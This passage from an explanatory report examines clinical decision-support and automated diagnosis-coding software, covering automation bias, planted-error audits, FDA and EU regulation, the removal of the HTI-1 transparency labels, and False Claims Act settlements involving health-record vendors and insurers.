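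Whether clinicians should approve the software's diagnoses or the software should review theirs depends on who makes more mistakes. For a rule that confirms diabetes from two valid results, having clinicians approve the diagnosis may be safe enough. For a program that gets one code in eight wrong, using the software as a reviewer is safer, because a warning that clinicians ignore adds no false diagnoses to the record. In either arrangement, a lack of objections is weak evidence that a diagnosis is correct. In the study by Korom and colleagues, independent physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's final rating of the diagnosis was green, meaning it raised no concern.

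### A reviewer that copies the clinician

Review works only if the software analyses the case independently. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians a version of GPT-4 that was supposed to analyse each case independently and then compare its conclusions with theirs. Some physicians saw its analysis before giving their own answers, and others answered first.

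Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first, and 75% before they saw any AI output. The first two scores did not differ significantly. Physicians scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first. This is unsurprising because the AI alone scored at least as well as any group, so deferring to it usually helped. The trial included no planted errors, so it cannot show which order protects better against bad advice.

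It did show that the reviewer was not independent. The model was instructed to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's answer. But in a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% of the time when it had not. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, report that clinicians' input can steer AI toward either kind of recommendation. The simplest remedy is to send the model only the patient's findings and have another program compare the two answers afterwards. AI Consult doesn't do this at the diagnosis step, where the record the model reads already contains the clinician's diagnosis.

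### Ways to catch more errors

Asking for the doctor's own judgement first is sensible, but the evidence for it is modest. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians had all recorded their own answers, yet they still abandoned 17 of 48 correct ones. Recording a first answer also lets an auditor see every change the software prompted and check whether it was an improvement.

There is better evidence for warning physicians about specific suggestions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had AI training. They diagnosed six cases using advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained deliberate errors in three of them. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light for each suggestion based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6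 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, and the traffic light helps only when the other models don't make the same error.

Penda's coaching got clinicians to act on more alerts, but a practice should be careful about rewarding clinicians for doing so. A clinician can clear a red alert by following bad advice, and about 4% of the alerts in the later trial were at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. If managers rank staff by unresolved alerts, clinicians can end up approving the software's decisions instead of making their own.

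Researchers plant errors to measure how often clinicians catch them, and a practice could do the same as a routine check. If the program added three false codes to the doctor's 60 each day, it would plant 60 over 20 working days. If she caught 39 of those, her detection rate would be about 65%, with a plausible range of 52 to 76%. The program would have to delete any planted code she approved before it reached the record or a bill. The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as a diagnosis that belongs to the patient's mother. None of the trials described here tested this as a routine safeguard, and planting errors this way doubles the number she meets, which may make her more alert.

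An auditor can estimate how many wrong codes the doctor approves, without using false codes, by having someone code a random sample of visits without seeing the software's output. The same sample provides clean training labels. But it has to be large. Before its larger studies, Penda reviewed 100 random cases from an earlier version of AI Consult and found no harmful output in the 99 it could assess, although the later panel rated 1.1% of red alerts plainly unsafe and inappropriate. If the doctor in the worked example catches 65% of the errors, about 1.8% of her approved codes are wrong, and a sample of 100 codes would include no wrong ones about one time in six. In a sample of 500, the auditor should find about nine.

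## Who is accountable for a wrong confirmation or code?

No single American law determines who is accountable for a wrong diagnosis code. Device law applies to the company that makes the software, malpractice law mostly to the clinician and the hospital, and fraud law to anyone who knowingly causes the government to pay a false claim. A code can be wrong even when no one has broken any of these laws.

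### One kidney code and the people behind it

Suppose a 70-year-old man with Medicare Advantage insurance has a blood test while he is dehydrated from a stomach bug, and his eGFR is 56. His clinic belongs to a hospital and uses a rule that confirms chronic kidney disease from one reading below 60. The software adds N18.31, the code for stage 3a, to his problem list. Two weeks later he sees his doctor about a rash. The billing program copies the problem list onto the claim, the doctor signs the visit note, and a billing company sends the claim to his insurer. The insurer reports the code to CMS, which pays the insurer an extra $100 a month (an invented figure) for him the following year. By summer his eGFR is 74, but the code is still on his problem list.

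No doctor ever diagnosed kidney disease, so the claim broke the coding guidelines from the start. Six people or companies could have stopped it.

| Who | What they did | What they could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Rule author | Left out KDIGO's three-month requirement | The guideline's definition |
| Software vendor | Let the rule write to the record without review | How many flagged patients had a normal result later |
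| Hospital | Switched the rule on and let billing copy the problem list | A sample of the rule's first codes |
| Doctor | Signed a note containing a code she had not written | The list of diagnoses above her signature |
| Billing company | Sent the claim | Whether the visit note mentions kidney disease |
| Insurer | Reported the code and certified its data as accurate | Whether a second result supports the code |

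If the code harms the man, for example because another doctor withholds a drug he needs, he would normally sue the doctor and the hospital. He would have to show that their care fell below the accepted standard and that this injured him. The vendor that wrote the rule is harder to hold liable, because the man has never dealt with it and its contract may make the hospital responsible for checking the output.

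Hospitals accept much of this responsibility in principle. In a fact sheet defending hospitals' use of AI, the American Hospital Association writes that providers have legal, ethical and contractual obligations to ensure appropriate coding, and it calls human validation essential. A hospital would therefore find it difficult to blame a wrong code entirely on its software.

### When decision support is a medical device

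The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. The maker may then have to give FDA evidence before selling it. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that does not bind the agency or anyone else, explains the four criteria that a program has to meet:

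1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern of measurements such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

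FDA reads the third criterion as excluding software that gives one specific diagnosis instead of a set of options. Developers disliked this because sometimes there is only one sensible answer. In January 2026, FDA announced that it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. In one of its examples, which is close to a confirming rule, software that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, provided that a clinician reviews and finalises it.

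Law firms describe this change differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* tells clients that software with a single recommendation can now fall outside the device definition. Covington notes that FDA has not changed its reading of the statute and has only chosen not to enforce it. The guidance supports Covington's version. A vendor that relies on the new policy is still selling a device, and FDA could reverse the policy without Congress. Covington also points out that FDA did not define "clinically appropriate".

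### A confirming rule against the four criteria

The diabetes rule for the 68-year-old woman meets the first two criteria fairly easily. FDA treats a single glucose result in the record as medical information. Repeated measurements are less clear because they can count as a pattern. FDA considers a series of readings of troponin, a marker of heart damage, over 24 hours to be a pattern, but it accepts software that interprets a hospital patient's daily metabolic panel. Two eGFR readings three months apart should therefore not count as a pattern.

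Some laboratory rules may not meet the second criterion. FDA generally accepts test results as medical information when someone uses the test as its labelling allows. If a rapid HbA1c device is labelled only for monitoring known diabetes, a rule that uses its results to diagnose diabetes may not qualify.

Under the third criterion, "diabetes confirmed" is a single diagnosis, so the rule depends on the January policy. The policy probably covers the woman's diagnosis, because her two results make other explanations improbable. It is much less likely to cover the man's kidney code, because dehydration is a common reason for one low reading, or a rule that concludes iron deficiency from low haemoglobin alone. A rule that accepts too little medical evidence is therefore also harder to defend legally. CureMD's five suggestions don't need the policy, because FDA accepts a prioritised list of diagnostic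 options.

The fourth criterion depends mostly on what the doctor can see. Here is how two displays of the same diabetes rule compare with FDA's recommendations.

| What FDA recommends providing | Display A: "Diabetes confirmed, E11.9" | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs and how to obtain them | Missing | Fasting glucose 133 mg/dL and HbA1c 6.8%, with dates; glucose requires an eight-hour fast |
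| The source, with its date or version | Missing | American Diabetes Association standards for 2026 |
| How the patient's data match the criteria | Missing | Both results are above the thresholds of 126 and 6.5% |
| Missing or unexpected data | Missing | "Fasting status not recorded" |
| How the developer tested the software | Missing | Results of a chart review, by type of patient |

Display A fails unless the labelling supplies the missing information. Display B should pass, because a doctor can repeat the whole calculation in a few seconds and see which fact to ask about.

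A learned model requires more explanation than rules do. In one of FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. FDA considers it a device because the doctor cannot see which information it used, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which variables mattered most. CureMD's SHAP values would help show which variables mattered most, and its paper describes how the researchers tested the model. The paper has no test results for the rules, so although they are easier to explain, they lack part of what FDA recommends.

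Software that meets the fourth criterion lets a doctor check its recommendation, but doctors often follow wrong advice that they could have checked. FDA therefore also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. Cooley criticises the agency for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper, published by an aeronautics institute. That criticism is fair, but later experiments with clinicians support the concern.

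When a program assigns a code before any doctor has seen the result, as CureMD's researchers describe, nobody is there to review the basis for the code. Such a program does not fit the third or fourth criterion. The January policy does not help, since a clinician finalises the output in FDA's diagnostic example, so the vendor would need another exemption.

### The exemption for billing software

The 2016 law has one. It also excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility, including the processing of claims and billing information. This exemption does not require that a clinician can review anything, so a vendor has a strong reason to prefer it. The same code can fall under either heading:

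| What the program does | What it relies on | Likely heading |
|---|---|---|
| Converts the doctor's words "type 2 diabetes" into E11.9 for the claim | The doctor's diagnosis | Billing |
| Compares two blood results with thresholds and writes E11.9 on the problem list | Laboratory values | Diagnosis |
| Finds abnormal results without a diagnosis and asks the doctor whether to add one | Both | Unclear |

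The third kind is the hardest to classify and probably the most valuable to sell. The vendor can market it as a way to recover lost revenue, but a doctor who sees the word "diabetes" next to her patient's results may start treatment. FDA judges a product by its intended use, and both the company's advertising and the product's design are evidence of that use. A vendor that promises better diagnosis in one brochure and better billing in another therefore weakens its claim to the billing exemption. CureMD would have difficulty claiming the exemption because its researchers call their program a decision support system for disease diagnosis.

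According to Covington, FDA has signalled that some clinical documentation software counts as administrative support, but its view of the full range of such tools remains unclear. Classifying software this way also doesn't account for how its codes are used later. An entry that a billing program creates can end up on the problem list, where the next doctor reads it as a diagnosis.

### The federal label that expires on 28 December

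A second set of federal rules covered what vendors must disclose. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, the HTI-1 rule required developers of certified systems to manage the risks of their predictive tools and disclose information about them. Developers had to show users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These included who built and paid for the tool, its training data, its performance and how the developer would monitor it.

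In a certified system, a learned model like CureMD's would have needed the label, but the requirement never covered rules that act silently. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health information technology association HIMSS, explains that HTI-1 covered non-predictive decision support only if the software actively presented it to users, which excluded support that starts an action without the user's knowledge. The kidney rule that put N18.31 on the man's problem list would therefore not have needed a label, although doctors are least able to question rules that act silently.

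ONC has now withdrawn most of this. In December 2025 it proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria and dropping the AI labels. The final rule, HTI-5, came out in October 2026. It removes only 14 criteria, but it still drops the 31 attributes and the risk management requirement for predictive tools. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that follow on 1 January, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

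According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three reasons for removing the labels: clinicians rarely opened them, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms falls under FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The first is probably true, but most of the public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the labels' main readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. The third reason leaves a gap, because FDA does not regulate software as a device if it meets the four criteria. FDA recommends that the makers of such software provide much of the same information, but does not check before sale that they have done so.

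### The rules in the European Union

European device law has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least a class IIa device, and an independent body must assess its maker before the product goes on sale. Display B of the diabetes rule could therefore avoid FDA regulation in the United States but still need certification in Germany. Software that only processes bills is not a medical device in Europe either.

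The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI in devices that need this outside assessment. The system must log events automatically, and its design must allow people to oversee it while remaining aware of automation bias. The Act as passed applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028, and a month later it proposed exempting medical devices from most of the direct duties. A rule base in which people wrote every threshold probably does not count as AI under the Act, so in a hybrid system where rules confirm diseases, the Act could require logs only for the learned half.

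A revised EU directive on product liability counts software as a product, so it covers both rule-based confirmation and learned suggestion. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient injured by defective software can claim compensation from the maker without proving that the maker was careless.

### What counts as knowing

When the US government pays the bill, the main law is the False Claims Act. It applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim, causes someone else to submit one, or keeps money they know they owe the government. The penalty is three times the government's loss plus a fixed sum for each claim. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers.

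Under the Act, a person acts knowingly if they know the information is false, deliberately avoid finding out, or recklessly disregard whether it is true. The government does not have to prove an intent to defraud. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in a case against the supermarket chain SuperValu that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed. A company that was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that its claims were false can't escape liability by having its lawyers find a reasonable interpretation of the rules afterwards.

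A program has no beliefs, so the question is always what people at the company were aware of. For the one-reading kidney rule, it might go like this:

| Situation at the hospital | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Nobody has noticed that the rule ignores duration | An honest or careless mistake, outside the Act |
| A manager reads in the vendor's manual that the rule uses one result, understands the risk and keeps billing | Reckless disregard |
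| The compliance office cancels its yearly audit because the last one found too many errors | Deliberate ignorance |
| An audit finds 30 of 50 kidney codes unsupported, and the hospital keeps sending them | Actual knowledge |

A court would decide each case on its facts, but the order of the rows shows why a software fault tends to become more serious over time. A wrong code is usually a mistake at first, but it may no longer be one after the software has repeated it a thousand times. Anyone who identifies an overpayment from Medicare has to report and return it, generally within 60 days.

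If the kidney rule mislabelled 400 members of one insurer, the extra $1,200 a year for each would total $480,000, and triple that is $1.44 million. The fixed penalty in 2025 was roughly $14,000 to $28,000 per claim, so if each patient's code counted as one false claim, the penalties would add at least $5.6 million.

The hospital doesn't receive any of the insurer's $480,000 unless the two share such payments, but it could still be liable for causing the false claims. The False Claims Act does not usually apply when a private insurer pays with its own money, so contracts and state law mostly govern the anaemia codes that the Blue Cross plans complain about.

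### The vendor that sold influence over its alerts

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, supplied electronic record software to doctors' offices. In January 2020 the Justice Department announced that the company would pay about $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. In a deferred prosecution agreement, Practice Fusion admitted taking payments from an opioid maker in return for an alert intended to increase opioid prescriptions. The opioid maker, Purdue Pharma, had paid nearly $1 million for the alert and pleaded guilty later that year to charges that included paying Practice Fusion.

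The civil part of the settlement also covered allegations about other drug companies, which Practice Fusion did not admit. According to the department, the company let its sponsors choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when it appeared and in some cases write the text. These are the decisions a rule author makes, and a doctor who saw the alert had no way to tell that a drug company had made them.

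The case shows that a vendor can be liable without submitting a bill. Doctors wrote the prescriptions, and pharmacies sent the claims. The case also shows that a doctor's final decision does little to protect patients if somebody has paid to influence the advice. The 31 attributes that ONC is dropping for predictive tools include who paid for the tool.

### Searching charts for codes to add

The other two cases concern insurers. Independent Health, a Medicare Advantage insurer in western New York, had a subsidiary called DxID that searched members' past medical records for additional diagnoses. DxID also sent doctors questions designed to support more codes, and did the same work for other insurers. The government alleged that the two companies knowingly submitted unsupported codes to raise Medicare's payments, and that DxID took a percentage of the extra money.

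In December 2024 Independent Health agreed to pay up to $98 million, of which $34.5 million was guaranteed and the rest depended on the company's finances. DxID's former chief executive separately agreed to pay $2 million. The settlement resolved the allegations without a court deciding whether they were true. A percentage fee is a warning sign for automated coding too, because a vendor that earns more for every added code has no reason to look for wrong ones.

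The Aetna settlement of March 2026 concerned codes that the insurer did not remove. According to the Justice Department's *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, Aetna paid coders to review members' charts for the 2015 payment year and list every condition the charts supported. It sent the newly found codes to CMS and collected more money. The reviews also found that the charts did not support some codes Aetna had already submitted, and the government alleges that Aetna left those codes in place to avoid paying money back.

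The second set of allegations covers morbid obesity codes for 2018 to 2023. The department says Aetna submitted these codes, or failed to delete them, for members whose recorded body mass index was inconsistent with the diagnosis. A simple rule could have compared the two. Phillips & Cohen's *Aetna Settles for $11.5 Million False Claims Act Case* (2026), from the whistleblower's lawyers, lists $11.5 million for this part of the settlement. The whistleblower, a former Aetna coding auditor, receives 17.5% of that, or $2,012,500. The settlement resolves allegations only, and there was no determination of liability.

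Independent Health accepted five years of outside monitoring as part of its settlement. According to HHS-OIG, the health department's inspector general, Aetna refused such an agreement, so the office reserved the right to exclude the company from federal health programmes.

Kaiser Permanente also settled for $556 million in January 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Sidley's *DOJ Continues Medicare Advantage Enforcement Focus with $541.5 Million Settlement* reports that a Florida group of medical providers settled for $541.5 million in August over allegedly invalid diagnosis codes. The Florida case matters to hospitals and clinics because the defendant treated patients rather than insuring them.

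The allegations against Aetna concern human coders, and none of the three cases tested a program that assigned codes by itself. But a hospital could use such a program in much the way Aetna is alleged to have used its coders. It could run its rule base over old records, add every diagnosis the rules find, and ignore every recorded diagnosis the rules fail to support. Because software can easily search for both missing and wrong codes, a hospital that looked only for missing codes would struggle to argue that it could not have found the wrong ones.

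### A record that leads back to the rule

Tracing responsibility requires a record of how each code came about, which the software can store at the moment it writes the code. For the man's kidney code, the entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Code | N18.31, added 4 March |
| Rule and version | Kidney rule, version 3: one eGFR below 60 |
| Rule's author and approver | Names and dates |
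| Guideline cited | KDIGO 2024 |
| Data used | Creatinine 1.36 mg/dL on 3 March; eGFR 56 by the 2021 equation |
| Learned model, if any | None |
| Clinician who approved the code | Nobody |
| Where the code went | Problem list, 4 March; claim, 18 March; insurer, 2 April |

The entry distinguishes failures that look identical on the claim. The rule's text shows that its author left out the duration. The empty approval field shows that the vendor's design or the hospital's settings allowed a code without a doctor's approval. The last field shows that billing copied the code to a visit about a rash.

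Recording the version number also lets the hospital repair the error. When the vendor corrects the rule, the hospital can list all the codes that version 3 produced, keep those that a later result supports, and remove the rest from the records and claims. Without the version number, staff would have to review every kidney code, including those that doctors assigned properly.

The log should record who approved each code, what the software displayed, how long the doctor had it open and what she changed. If a doctor approves 60 codes within two minutes, her approval is weak evidence that she agreed with any of them, and the hospital that gave her 60 codes to approve shares the responsibility for any that are wrong.

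Records of this kind have already been useful in another federal programme. In a Medicare pilot that uses AI to decide whether to approve treatments in advance, the software approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic. Because both sets of decisions were recorded, it is possible to calculate that the reviewers reversed more than half of the software's non-approvals. The figures became public only after a lawsuit over access to records.

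American certification rules require much less. In January, Holland & Knight (2026) noted that ONC's proposal would have removed the requirement that record systems be able to produce audit reports. Gayed (2026) reports in an investment newsletter, *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, that the final rule kept every privacy and security requirement, so the audit report requirement appears to remain. But these reports are mainly meant to show who opened or changed a record, and they need not show which version of a rule assigned a code or which results it used.

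Companies also have a reason not to keep better logs, because a log can become evidence against them. Aetna's own chart reviews were the basis for much of the government's case. A hospital's lawyers might prefer a system that does not record how many codes went through without a doctor. The False Claims Act discourages this somewhat, since it treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it is hard to prove that someone chose not to find out.

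Hospitals can fill part of the gap through their contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to demand the 31 attributes when they buy software and again with every model update. They could also ask for the log described here, notice of every rule change, and a list of affected patients whenever the vendor finds a fault. A large hospital system can probably insist on such terms, but a family practice with three doctors usually has to accept the vendor's standard contract.
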